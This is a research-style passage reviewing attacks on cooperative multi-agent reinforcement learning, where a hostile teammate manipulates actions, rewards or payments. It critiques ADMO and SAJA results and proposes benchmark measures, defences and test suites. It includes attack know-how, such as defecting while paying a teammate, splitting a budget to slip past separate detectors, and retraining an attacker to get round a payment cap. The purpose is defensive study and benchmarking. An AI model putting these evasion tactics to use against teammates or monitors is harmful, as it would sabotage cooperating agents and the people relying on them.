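Li and colleagues report no run that limits ADMO to manipulating only actions or only payments while keeping its budget the same. Their robot simulations switch between tactics that manipulate payments and tactics that manipulate actions, but this only compares the single tactics with one another. They compare ADMO with the single tactics in just one remark, that ADMO is "more effective in a single strategy-based attacking method". They probably meant "than" instead of "in", but they give no numbers for the comparison.

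Most of the games could not have shown an advantage for the combined attack. Success in ER(2,1), ER(4,3) and every version of Stag Hunt requires all the agents. An attacker that refuses to take part therefore reduces success to zero, and manipulating rewards as well cannot lower it further. The same is true of the Prisoner's Dilemma if success means that everyone cooperates.

ER(4,2) is the informative case because the team has one more agent than it needs. In Nikkhoo and colleagues' experiments, the team still completed this task when the attacker did nothing and when it minimised its own reward. ADMO cut success from 80–90% to below 30%, but the combined attack may not explain the difference, because ADMO's victims were Reciprocators and Nikkhoo and colleagues' were LIO agents. Three honest LIO agents can reward one another for pulling the lever. Reciprocators have no such payments, and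 since an exit ends the episode, the agent at the door has no time to return the favour. Their cooperation in this game may be so fragile that one uncooperative teammate can break it. Running the idle attacker against Reciprocators in ER(4,2) would show whether that alone causes the drop.

The combined attack, ADMO, did not outperform simpler attacks on the victims that both PIMbot papers tested. Against LIO in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an attacker that only ignored payments reached its maximum reward of 0, while ADMO changed almost nothing. In Escape Room, a constant payment of 50 reduced LIO teams' success to nearly zero. Li and colleagues report no such drop for ADMO against LIO. ADMO may have been maximising its own margin in these tests, which would make it unfair to compare the damage, but the Prisoner's Dilemma result concerns the attacker's own reward.

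No later study appears to have tested action and reward manipulation both separately and together on several learners. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites only two papers on attacks that corrupt the rewards or actions of several learners, one by Liu and Lai and one by Wu and colleagues, both from 2023. Its survey is brief and the paper is on a different subject, so it may have missed some studies. The closest experiment is still Liu and Lai's three-state game, where the combined attack succeeded and two particular attacks that each manipulated only actions or only rewards failed.

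### Two games in which paying and acting should beat either alone

The payoffs show that an attacker who is also a participant can benefit from a second means of manipulation. The following calculations, which are not in either PIMbot paper, assume a teammate that learns to maximise its total reward, including payments.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an extra reward of more than 1 for cooperating is enough to make the teammate cooperate. The table gives environment rewards per round.

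| Attacker's strategy | Attacker | Teammate | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects and pays nothing | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Cooperates and pays for cooperation | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Defects and pays for cooperation | 0 | −3 | −3 |

The attacker earns most by defecting and paying at the same time. This is true even if it has to cover the payment itself, because a payment of just over 1 lowers the values in the last two rows equally. All three rows match the results from Zhou and colleagues for ordinary learners and from Yang and colleagues for LIO agents.

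The ranking changes if the attacker's aim is damage. In this game, the team loses 4 when the attacker defects without paying. Adding the payment makes the attack more profitable but reduces the team's loss to 3.

In Stag Hunt, manipulating rewards as well as actions can make the attack more destructive. Suppose there are two agents and a failed stag hunt gives no reward. If the attacker always hunts hares, the teammate learns to do the same, both get a reward of 1, and the team's average score is 0.2. Now suppose the attacker also gives the teammate a reward of 2 for hunting the stag. This is more than the 1 it would get for a hare, so the teammate keeps hunting a stag it can never catch. Its environment reward is 0, the attacker's is 1, and the average score falls to 0.1. In a team of four, the same strategy lowers the score to 0.05.

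Neither manipulating actions nor manipulating rewards achieves this alone. Without payments, the teammate can always get a reward of 1 by hunting hares. If the attacker only makes payments and otherwise acts to earn as much as possible, it will join a teammate that hunts the stag. Paying the teammate enough to hunt hares instead would leave both with 1.

The near-zero scores that Li and colleagues report would fit this strategy, but ADMO's losses discourage it because they count the rewards that the attacker gives the teammate as part of the teammate's return. A reward above 1 from the attacker more than makes up for the hare that the teammate gives up. Losses that counted only environment rewards would not discourage the strategy in this way.

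### A joint attack on observations and actions

Guo, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *SAJA*, made the comparison that is missing for ADMO, but with false observations instead of false rewards. They attacked teams trained with two common algorithms, MADDPG and FACMAC, in simulated chases where three agents pursued one target or six pursued two.

The attack has full access to the victims' neural networks, including the critic, a network that estimates the return from a state and a joint action. At every step it works in two phases:

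1. It alters the observations of one or more randomly chosen agents, which then choose new actions.
2. It alters those new actions before the environment receives them.

In each phase, the attacker takes 20 small steps to increase

$$-\alpha\,Q(s',a')+\beta\left\lVert a'-a^{(0)}\right\rVert .$$

Here $Q$ is the critic's estimate for the altered state $s'$ and action $a'$, and $a^{(0)}$ is the action the agents would have chosen without interference. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 0.01 and 0.99. The attacker may change each number in an observation by at most 0.02 and each number in an action, which ranges from −1 to 1, by at most 0.05. Each single attack is the combined attack with one phase switched off, so the three versions are otherwise identical.

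Guo, Liu and Zhou ran each version five times for 500 episodes. The joint attack reduced the team's reward more than either single attack did in 10 of 12 settings with ordinary teams and in 13 of 15 with teams that had trained against attacks. The table shows the results for the three-agent FACMAC team, which had the largest loss. Its reward without an attack was 194.7.

| Agents attacked | Loss from observations only | Loss from actions only | Sum of the two | Loss from joint attack | Loss from random noise in both |
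|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 9.3 | 7.0 | 16.2 | 15.0 | 11.6 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 15.3 | 20.8 | 19.3 | 17.4 |

Guo, Liu and Zhou interpret their results as synergy between the two kinds of interference. In this table, however, the joint attack does about as much damage as the two single attacks added together, as one would expect if each worked independently. The differences are also small compared with the variation between episodes, whose standard deviation is about 90. If the 2,500 episodes in each setting are independent, the gap of 4 between the joint attack and the action attack on all three agents is only about 1.5 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

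The observation attack was also a weak baseline. In all 12 settings with ordinary teams, random observation noise of the same size did more damage than the optimised attack. A stronger observation attack might have reduced the joint attack's lead.

Training against attacks gave mixed protection. Three-agent MADDPG teams trained this way lost between 3.9% and 7.0% of their reward to the joint attack, compared with 2.6% to 5.4% for the ordinary team. Guo, Liu and Zhou suggest that better-trained networks give the attacker more accurate gradients. But the team trained with PAAD, a defence against false observations, started with a higher reward and still earned more than the ordinary team under the same attack.

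### How the budget changes the answer

The joint attacker in these tests could use both allowances, 0.02 and 0.05, while each single attacker had only one. Guo, Liu and Zhou therefore ran a second experiment on the three-agent FACMAC team. They fixed the sum of the two allowances at five levels from 0.02 to 0.10 and tried 11 ways to divide each total.

The joint attack needed a smaller total budget than the action attack but a larger one than the observation attack. With 0.03 for observations and 0.03 for actions, it did about as much damage as an action attack with 0.08 or an observation attack with 0.04. No joint attack outperformed an observation attack with a larger total budget. If only the total matters, an attacker with a budget of 0.06 would have done better putting most or all of it into observations.

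Guo, Liu and Zhou still consider the joint attack stealthier because its largest single change is 0.03 instead of 0.04. This is reasonable if separate detectors monitor observations and actions, each with its own threshold, because changing both then gives the attacker an additional allowance. If the defender limits the total change, both kinds of change must share one allowance. The total is also hard to interpret here. Each agent's observation contains 16 numbers and its action only two, so equal allowances permit far more change to observations.

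The same problem arises with rewards, because there is no natural way to equate false rewards or payments with manipulated actions. ADMO could therefore outperform an attacker that manipulates only actions or only rewards when each has its own limit, but do worse than that attacker when both count toward a shared limit.

The size of SAJA's advantage does not carry over to rewards, because its victims had finished training and a trained policy takes no reward as input. Both parts of its attack also have the same effect, pushing the executed action away from the one the agents would have chosen. In the theorems on learners, by contrast, the override controls the next state and the false reward penalises the unwanted choice. These different effects give a stronger reason to expect an advantage from combining them than SAJA's results do.

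## How combined attacks should be benchmarked

Nobody has yet compared ADMO with versions of itself that can manipulate only actions or only rewards. A benchmark for this should train the same victims on the same task under four conditions: no attack, actions only, rewards only, and both. The attackers should have the same goal, knowledge and training time, so that they differ only in what they can manipulate.

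### Two measures

Let $D_A$, $D_R$ and $D_{AR}$ be the damage done by manipulating actions, rewards and both, where damage is the drop in a chosen score compared with no attack. The interaction is

$$I=D_{AR}-D_A-D_R .$$

In this comparison, action manipulation and reward manipulation each have their own budget, and the combined attacker gets both. The interaction is positive if the combined attack does more damage than the sum of the damage each attack does alone.

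The equal-budget advantage gives all three attackers the same total budget $B$:

$$E(B)=D_{AR}(B)-\max\{D_A(B),\,D_R(B)\}.$$

It measures whether an attacker with limited resources gains anything from having a second lever.

An optimal combined attacker never scores below zero on the second measure, because it can spend its whole budget $B$ on one lever and so use any single-lever attack within that budget. If the measured advantage is clearly negative, training has failed to find the best combined attack. To make this less likely, researchers can start some of the combined attacker's training runs from the best single-lever attacks. These conclusions hold only if the attackers were trained to maximise the damage that $E$ measures and the combined attacker can choose how to divide its budget.

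For example, if a team succeeds in 90% of episodes without an attack, an attacker can lower its success rate by at most 90 percentage points.

| Invented task | Actions only | Rewards only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-redundant: every agent is needed | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Redundant: the team can spare an agent | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

In the non-redundant task, the combined attack cannot do more than 0.9 damage, and an optimal one cannot do less. The interaction is therefore −0.9 before anyone runs the combined attack, and it reveals nothing about how the levers work together. In general, if $D_{\max}$ is the most damage possible, the interaction for an optimal attacker must satisfy

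$$-\min\{D_A,D_R\}\;\le\; I\;\le\; D_{\max}-D_A-D_R .$$

In the redundant task these limits are −0.1 and 0.6, so a result of 0.4 is informative.

A combined attack with a positive interaction may still do no more damage than a single lever given the same total budget. Suppose each single lever in the redundant task had a budget of 50 and the combined attacker had 100. If manipulating rewards alone with a budget of 100 also did 0.7 damage, the second lever would add nothing. This can happen when a lever works only above a threshold. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, adding 0.6 to a teammate's reward for cooperating leaves defection as its best response, but adding 1.2 makes cooperation better.

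In the StarCraft experiments by Guo and colleagues, manipulating rewards alone reduced every team's win rate to zero, so a combined attack could not have lowered it further. A finer score, such as average team reward, would not have solved this problem. For the QMIX team on one map, average reward fell from 19.74 to 5.32 under the reward attack and to 10.07 under the traitor attack. These losses add up to 24.09, more than the team had to lose, so the interaction would have to be negative even if the two tests were otherwise comparable. Researchers should instead weaken the attacks until each alone does only moderate damage, for instance by reversing 1% of the rewards rather than 10%.

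### The price of an override

A shared budget needs an exchange rate between the two kinds of manipulation. Let $n_A$ be the number of overridden actions, $c_R$ the total change to rewards, and $\rho$ the number of overrides that cost as much as one unit of reward. The attacker must then satisfy

$$n_A+\rho\,c_R\le B .$$

Liu and Lai use $\rho=1$ in their attack cost. This choice hardly matters for their theorems, because a sub-linear cost remains sub-linear for any fixed $\rho$. But in an experiment with a finite budget, it can change which attack performs best.

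The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how the benefit of a combined attack depends on $\rho$. Suppose that Agent 1 cooperates and an interceptor wants Agent 2 to do the same. As calculated earlier, the interceptor has to override defections with probability $q$ and deduct $d$ from their reward so that $q+d$ exceeds 1. Each attempted defection then costs it $q+\rho d$ on average. At $\rho=0.5$, the lowest-cost attack is to deduct just over 1 and override nothing, which costs about 0.5, so adding overrides doesn't help. At $\rho=2$, the same deduction costs about 2, but overriding every defection and deducting a tiny amount costs only slightly more than 1, about half as much. The tiny deduction is necessary because overrides alone never make cooperation strictly better.

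No single rate $\rho$ is correct for every application, so results should cover a range of values, such as 0.1 to 10. An advantage that appears only near $\rho=5$ is much weaker evidence than one that appears across the whole range. Measuring reward changes as a share of the task's normal reward range would also keep the results from depending on the reward's units.

False rewards should stay within the range agents normally see. Without this limit, an attacker can always succeed by changing rewards alone, but Liu and Lai point out that agents could easily notice rewards outside that range. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if Agent 1 defects, deducting more than 1 from Agent 2's reward for defecting would push it below −3, the lowest payoff in the game. For peer incentives, the normal range is whatever honest teammates can send. PIMbot's incentive of 50 belongs in a separate test of whether agents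 check the incentives they receive.

The measured size of an attack should also include a hostile team member's own actions. Otherwise the member can stand still forever without adding to that size. One option is to train an honest agent for the same position, then count the steps at which the attacker acts differently than that agent would have. Its payments could likewise be measured by how much they differ from what the honest agent would have paid.

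### Gain, loss, welfare and detection

A single "success rate" can hide an attack's separate effects. The table compares three attacks on one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with mutual cooperation. It counts only environment rewards and assumes the teammate learns its best response.

| Attack | Attacker's gain | Victim's loss | Loss of team welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only: defects | −1 | 1 | 2 |
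| Rewards only: cooperates and pays for cooperation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both: defects and pays for cooperation | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The interaction is $2-1-0=1$ when measured by the victim's loss and $1-2-0=-1$ when measured by team welfare. The equal-budget advantage in team welfare would also be negative, but this would not indicate poor training if the attacker was trying to increase its own reward. A benchmark should therefore report attacker gain, victims' loss, team welfare and payments separately, and state which of the first three the attacker was trained on.

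Benchmarks should score detectability separately, for example by the share of attacks that a detector catches when it raises a false alarm in 1% of honest episodes. One detector should monitor actions, another rewards, and a third both. An attacker that makes small changes to each may escape the first two but not the third. A detector that monitors both can also check whether different actions still lead to different outcomes, which is not the case under Liu and Lai's combined attack. Li and colleagues suggest monitoring trends in welfare, the variance of payments and conflicts between gradients. An alarm that responds only to high variance would miss a constant payment.

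The effects of an attack can also continue after it ends. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a trained policy's robustness from its resilience. Robustness is the policy's expected return while a disturbance continues, and resilience is its expected return from the state the disturbance left behind, with no further interference.

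An attack during training damages the policy as well as the state. Researchers should therefore switch the attack off and measure the victims' return twice, first with their policies frozen and then after further learning. The first measurement is needed to detect the harm from attacks like Liu and Lai's exchange attack, which causes no loss until the attacker withdraws.

### Tasks, learners and the number of runs

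Benchmarks should vary redundancy while keeping the team size fixed. In Escape Room with six agents, requiring five, four, three or two at the lever gives a redundancy of 0, 1, 2 or 3. A single idle attacker can block success only in the first version, so reward manipulation can matter in the other three. Stag Hunt needs a similar variant in which catching the stag doesn't require every hunter.

Benchmark results also depend on the learning algorithm and its settings. Li, Mao and colleagues tested three algorithms on 18 tasks involving robot hands, drones, traffic signals and power grids. MADDPG performed better under interference in actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO performed better under interference in observations. In 9 of the 18 tasks, settings such as the learning rate mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Better settings alone raised robustness by an average of 34.78% and resilience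 by 60.34%. A new defence could therefore look effective because its designers tuned it more carefully than the undefended team, so both need equal tuning.

Benchmarks for combined attacks should include LIO agents, Reciprocators and ordinary policy gradient learners as victims. The ordinary learners should be tested with and without a baseline, because a baseline removes most of the noise caused by adding a constant to the reward.

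The interaction is harder to measure precisely than a single average because it combines four of them. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score between independent training runs and each condition has $n$ runs, the standard error of the interaction is

$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt n}.$$

With $\sigma=0.2$, the 95% confidence interval for the interaction is about ±0.53 with three runs per condition and ±0.26 with ten, so ten runs would be enough to distinguish the invented interaction of 0.4 from zero, but three would not. Narrowing the interval to ±0.1 takes about 62 runs per condition. Mguni and colleagues used three random seeds for MARTA and reported 95% intervals, while the PIMbot experiments used ten runs.

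Testing one trained team many times does not replace repeating the training. Guo and colleagues played 32 games per experiment, and even for that one team, zero wins in 32 games is compatible with a true win rate of up to about 9%.

When a combined attack is compared with the better of two single attacks (on actions alone or rewards alone) at equal budget, its advantage tends to be understated. This is because picking the single attack with the higher average damage over noisy runs tends to overstate how much damage that attack does. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the better single attack on one set of runs and measuring its damage on another.

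### What the attacker knows

A benchmark should give all attackers the same information and repeat the comparison at several levels of knowledge. Liu and Lai's test on the three-state game compared attackers with unequal knowledge. The d-portion attack, which manipulates only actions, and the η-gap attack, which manipulates only rewards, need detailed knowledge of the game, while the combined attack needs only the target policy. An attacker without this knowledge of the game cannot check whether manipulating only actions or only rewards would be enough.

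Manipulating both actions and rewards can therefore be valuable because it reduces the information an attacker needs. In Liu and Lai's second case, the action-only, reward-only and combined attacks all succeeded, so a fully informed attacker could have succeeded by manipulating either actions or rewards alone. An attacker that knew only the target policy could have used only the combined attack. A benchmark that tested only fully informed attackers would miss this benefit.

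The description of a hostile team member should specify whether that member can see its teammates' rewards, payments to one another and learning rules, since ADMO and LIO both depend on some of this information.

### Does switching help?

A test of an attacker that switches between self-interest and disruption needs five versions:

1. One always pursues its own reward.
2. One always tries to reduce the team's reward.
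3. One switches at random.
4. One follows a fixed schedule, such as cooperating for the first half of training and disrupting the second.
5. One uses the adaptive rule.

An attacker that switches modes at random should spend as much time in each mode as the adaptive attacker and switch equally often. Otherwise, a difference in results could come from the amount of disruption instead of its timing. A good fixed schedule replays the adaptive attacker's switch times from an earlier run. If the replay works just as well against a new team, the adaptive attacker gains nothing from observing its victims.

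Mguni and colleagues made part of this comparison for action faults. They replaced MARTA's learned Switcher with a trigger that caused a fault with probability $p$ at each step and chose the agent at random. In the game of tag, teams trained with the learned Switcher performed much better than teams trained with the random trigger. This shows that learning when and where to cause faults can help train a defence. The experiment does not test switching between goals, because MARTA's attacker has only one goal.

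The scores need a common scale too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the purely selfish attacker gains 8 in reward and reduces its victims' reward by 1, while the purely disruptive one gains 0 and reduces theirs by 9. If the modes did not affect each other, an attacker that spent half its time in each would gain 4 and reduce its victims' reward by 5. An adaptive attacker that gained 5 and reduced their reward by 7 would beat that mixture on both measures. One that gained 6 and reduced their reward by 3 would only match an attacker that spent three quarters of its time in the selfish mode.

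The published version of ADMO never changes its mode, so it would need a switching rule before it could be tested this way. Without one, researchers could still compare its adaptive weights with fixed weights in each mode.

Switching might be especially effective against defences that try to identify the hostile agent. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, train agents to infer from past behaviour which teammate is an adversary. Their model assumes that the adversary stays the same throughout an episode. Mguni and colleagues compared this defence with MARTA. The two performed about equally well when the same agent always malfunctioned, but MARTA did better in all four environments when the faults moved from agent to agent. An attacker that cooperates until its teammates trust it would test a related weakness.

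### Defended victims

Li and colleagues propose several safeguards against PIMbot but test none of them. Benchmarks should test each safeguard under all four attack conditions, because it may stop one type of manipulation but not the other.

| Defence | What it should limit | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Payment caps | Oversized payments | Misleading payments below the cap |
| Exploration independent of payments | Learners stuck in an early habit | Payments that make harmful behaviour more rewarding |
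| Authenticated messages | Payments that an outsider forges, alters or replays | A team member's own payments |
| Tamper-evident audit logs | Attacks that continue unnoticed | Damage done before anyone reads the log |

The condition without an attack shows how much a defence harms normal performance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, LIO agents need to give each other rewards of more than 1 to make cooperation worthwhile, so capping these rewards below 1 would prevent the cooperation the defence was meant to protect. A cap of 3, LIO's usual maximum in that game, would still allow an attacker to defect while giving its teammate a reward of just over 1 to cooperate.

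Benchmarks should test authentication separately against interceptors and hostile team members, because it can prove which agent sent a payment but not that the payment is honest. Authentication also doesn't protect environment rewards unless their source signs them. An audit log can expose overrides only if it records both the action an agent chose and the action the environment executed, in a place the attacker cannot reach.

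A benchmark must train a new attacker against each defence. Li, Guo and colleagues prove that a most harmful adversary exists against any fixed team policy, and the attacker can search for it with ordinary reinforcement learning, as in McMahan and colleagues' method. Changing the defence changes the attacker's learning problem, so an attacker trained against one defence may not be close to the worst case for another. If the team is still learning, a failed attack is weaker evidence that the defence works.

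A payment cap of 2.5 in ER(2,1) shows what can go wrong. Suppose that the attacker pays this amount at every step and would go along with any plan for getting out, as in the earlier calculation. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying for all five steps is worth 12.25 to its teammate, while leaving at once is worth 12.5. The cap seems to keep staying from becoming the better choice. But a retrained attacker could pay only when the teammate stays put. Staying would still be worth 12.25, but leaving at once would now be worth only 10. The cap would have to be below

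$$\frac{10}{1+0.99+0.99^2+0.99^3+0.99^4}\approx 2.04$$

to keep leaving at once more valuable than never leaving. A test that used only the original constant payment would have approved a cap that was too high.

Testing every combination of four attack conditions, four levels of redundancy, three algorithms and five defence settings (no defence and the four in the table) would take 14,880 training runs, with 62 runs for each of the 240 combinations. Varying the exchange rate or the attacker's knowledge would add more. A sensible first step would be to test undefended LIO teams in Escape Room under all four attack conditions at two levels of redundancy, which needs only eight combinations.

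### What existing test suites cover

None of the main robustness suites contains this whole design. Guo and colleagues, who used the MARLSafe framework for their StarCraft experiments, argue that a team is secure only if it withstands attacks on observations, actions and rewards, since an attacker could choose any of them. But they test each kind of attack separately, so a team could pass all three tests and still fail when an attacker combines them.

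*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing action and reward manipulation together. It has more than 60 tasks, including 12 in which several agents control parts of the same simulated robot. Separate modules, called disruptors, can alter the observed state, the observed reward, the executed action and the environment itself. The changes may be random or adversarial and may occur at every step or less often. Gu and colleagues say the suite includes tasks with disruptions at every stage, although not every task supports every type.

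Gu and colleagues' framework would need some changes to run Liu and Lai's combined attack. The framework's reward disruptor is defined to receive only the true reward, but the attack also depends on the state and the agent's action, because it falsifies the reward only when the agent departs from the target policy. A combined benchmark should still copy the framework's practice of scoring agents by their true rewards, not the false ones they observed.

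The 2025 study by Li, Mao and colleagues is much larger, with 82,620 experiments that took about 230,000 hours of graphics processor time. It covers 13 types of interference: six with observations, six with actions and one with the environment. None affects rewards, which would have made no difference because the policies tested were already trained. Policies that withstood interference with every agent's actions could fail when a single agent's observations were wrong. Robustness to one kind of attack was therefore a poor guide to robustness to another, which still supports testing combined attacks directly. The study also found that teams that cooperated better were more robust to mild interference, but this link weakened as the interference grew, so a benchmark should use several attack budgets.

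Melting Pot tests how agents behave among unfamiliar partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced more than 80 test scenarios, which use trained agents as part of the environment that others face. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) more than doubled the suite's size and added standard evaluation scripts. Its main score is the average return of the agents under test. The games include Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, according to *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025), which uses both.

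A hostile partner would fit easily into a Melting Pot scenario, but it could attack only through actions, because the suite tests saved copies of agents after training. Testing reward manipulation would require the attacker to be present during training.

| Suite | Manipulates actions | Manipulates rewards | Both together | Payments between agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARLSafe | Yes | Yes | No | No |
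| Robust Gymnasium | Yes | Yes | Possible | No |
| Li, Mao and colleagues' study | Yes | No | No | No |
| Melting Pot | Only through partners' behaviour | No | No | No |

The LIO software already has a payment channel and runs Escape Room, so adding the four attack conditions there would probably take less work than adding peer incentives to any of these suites.
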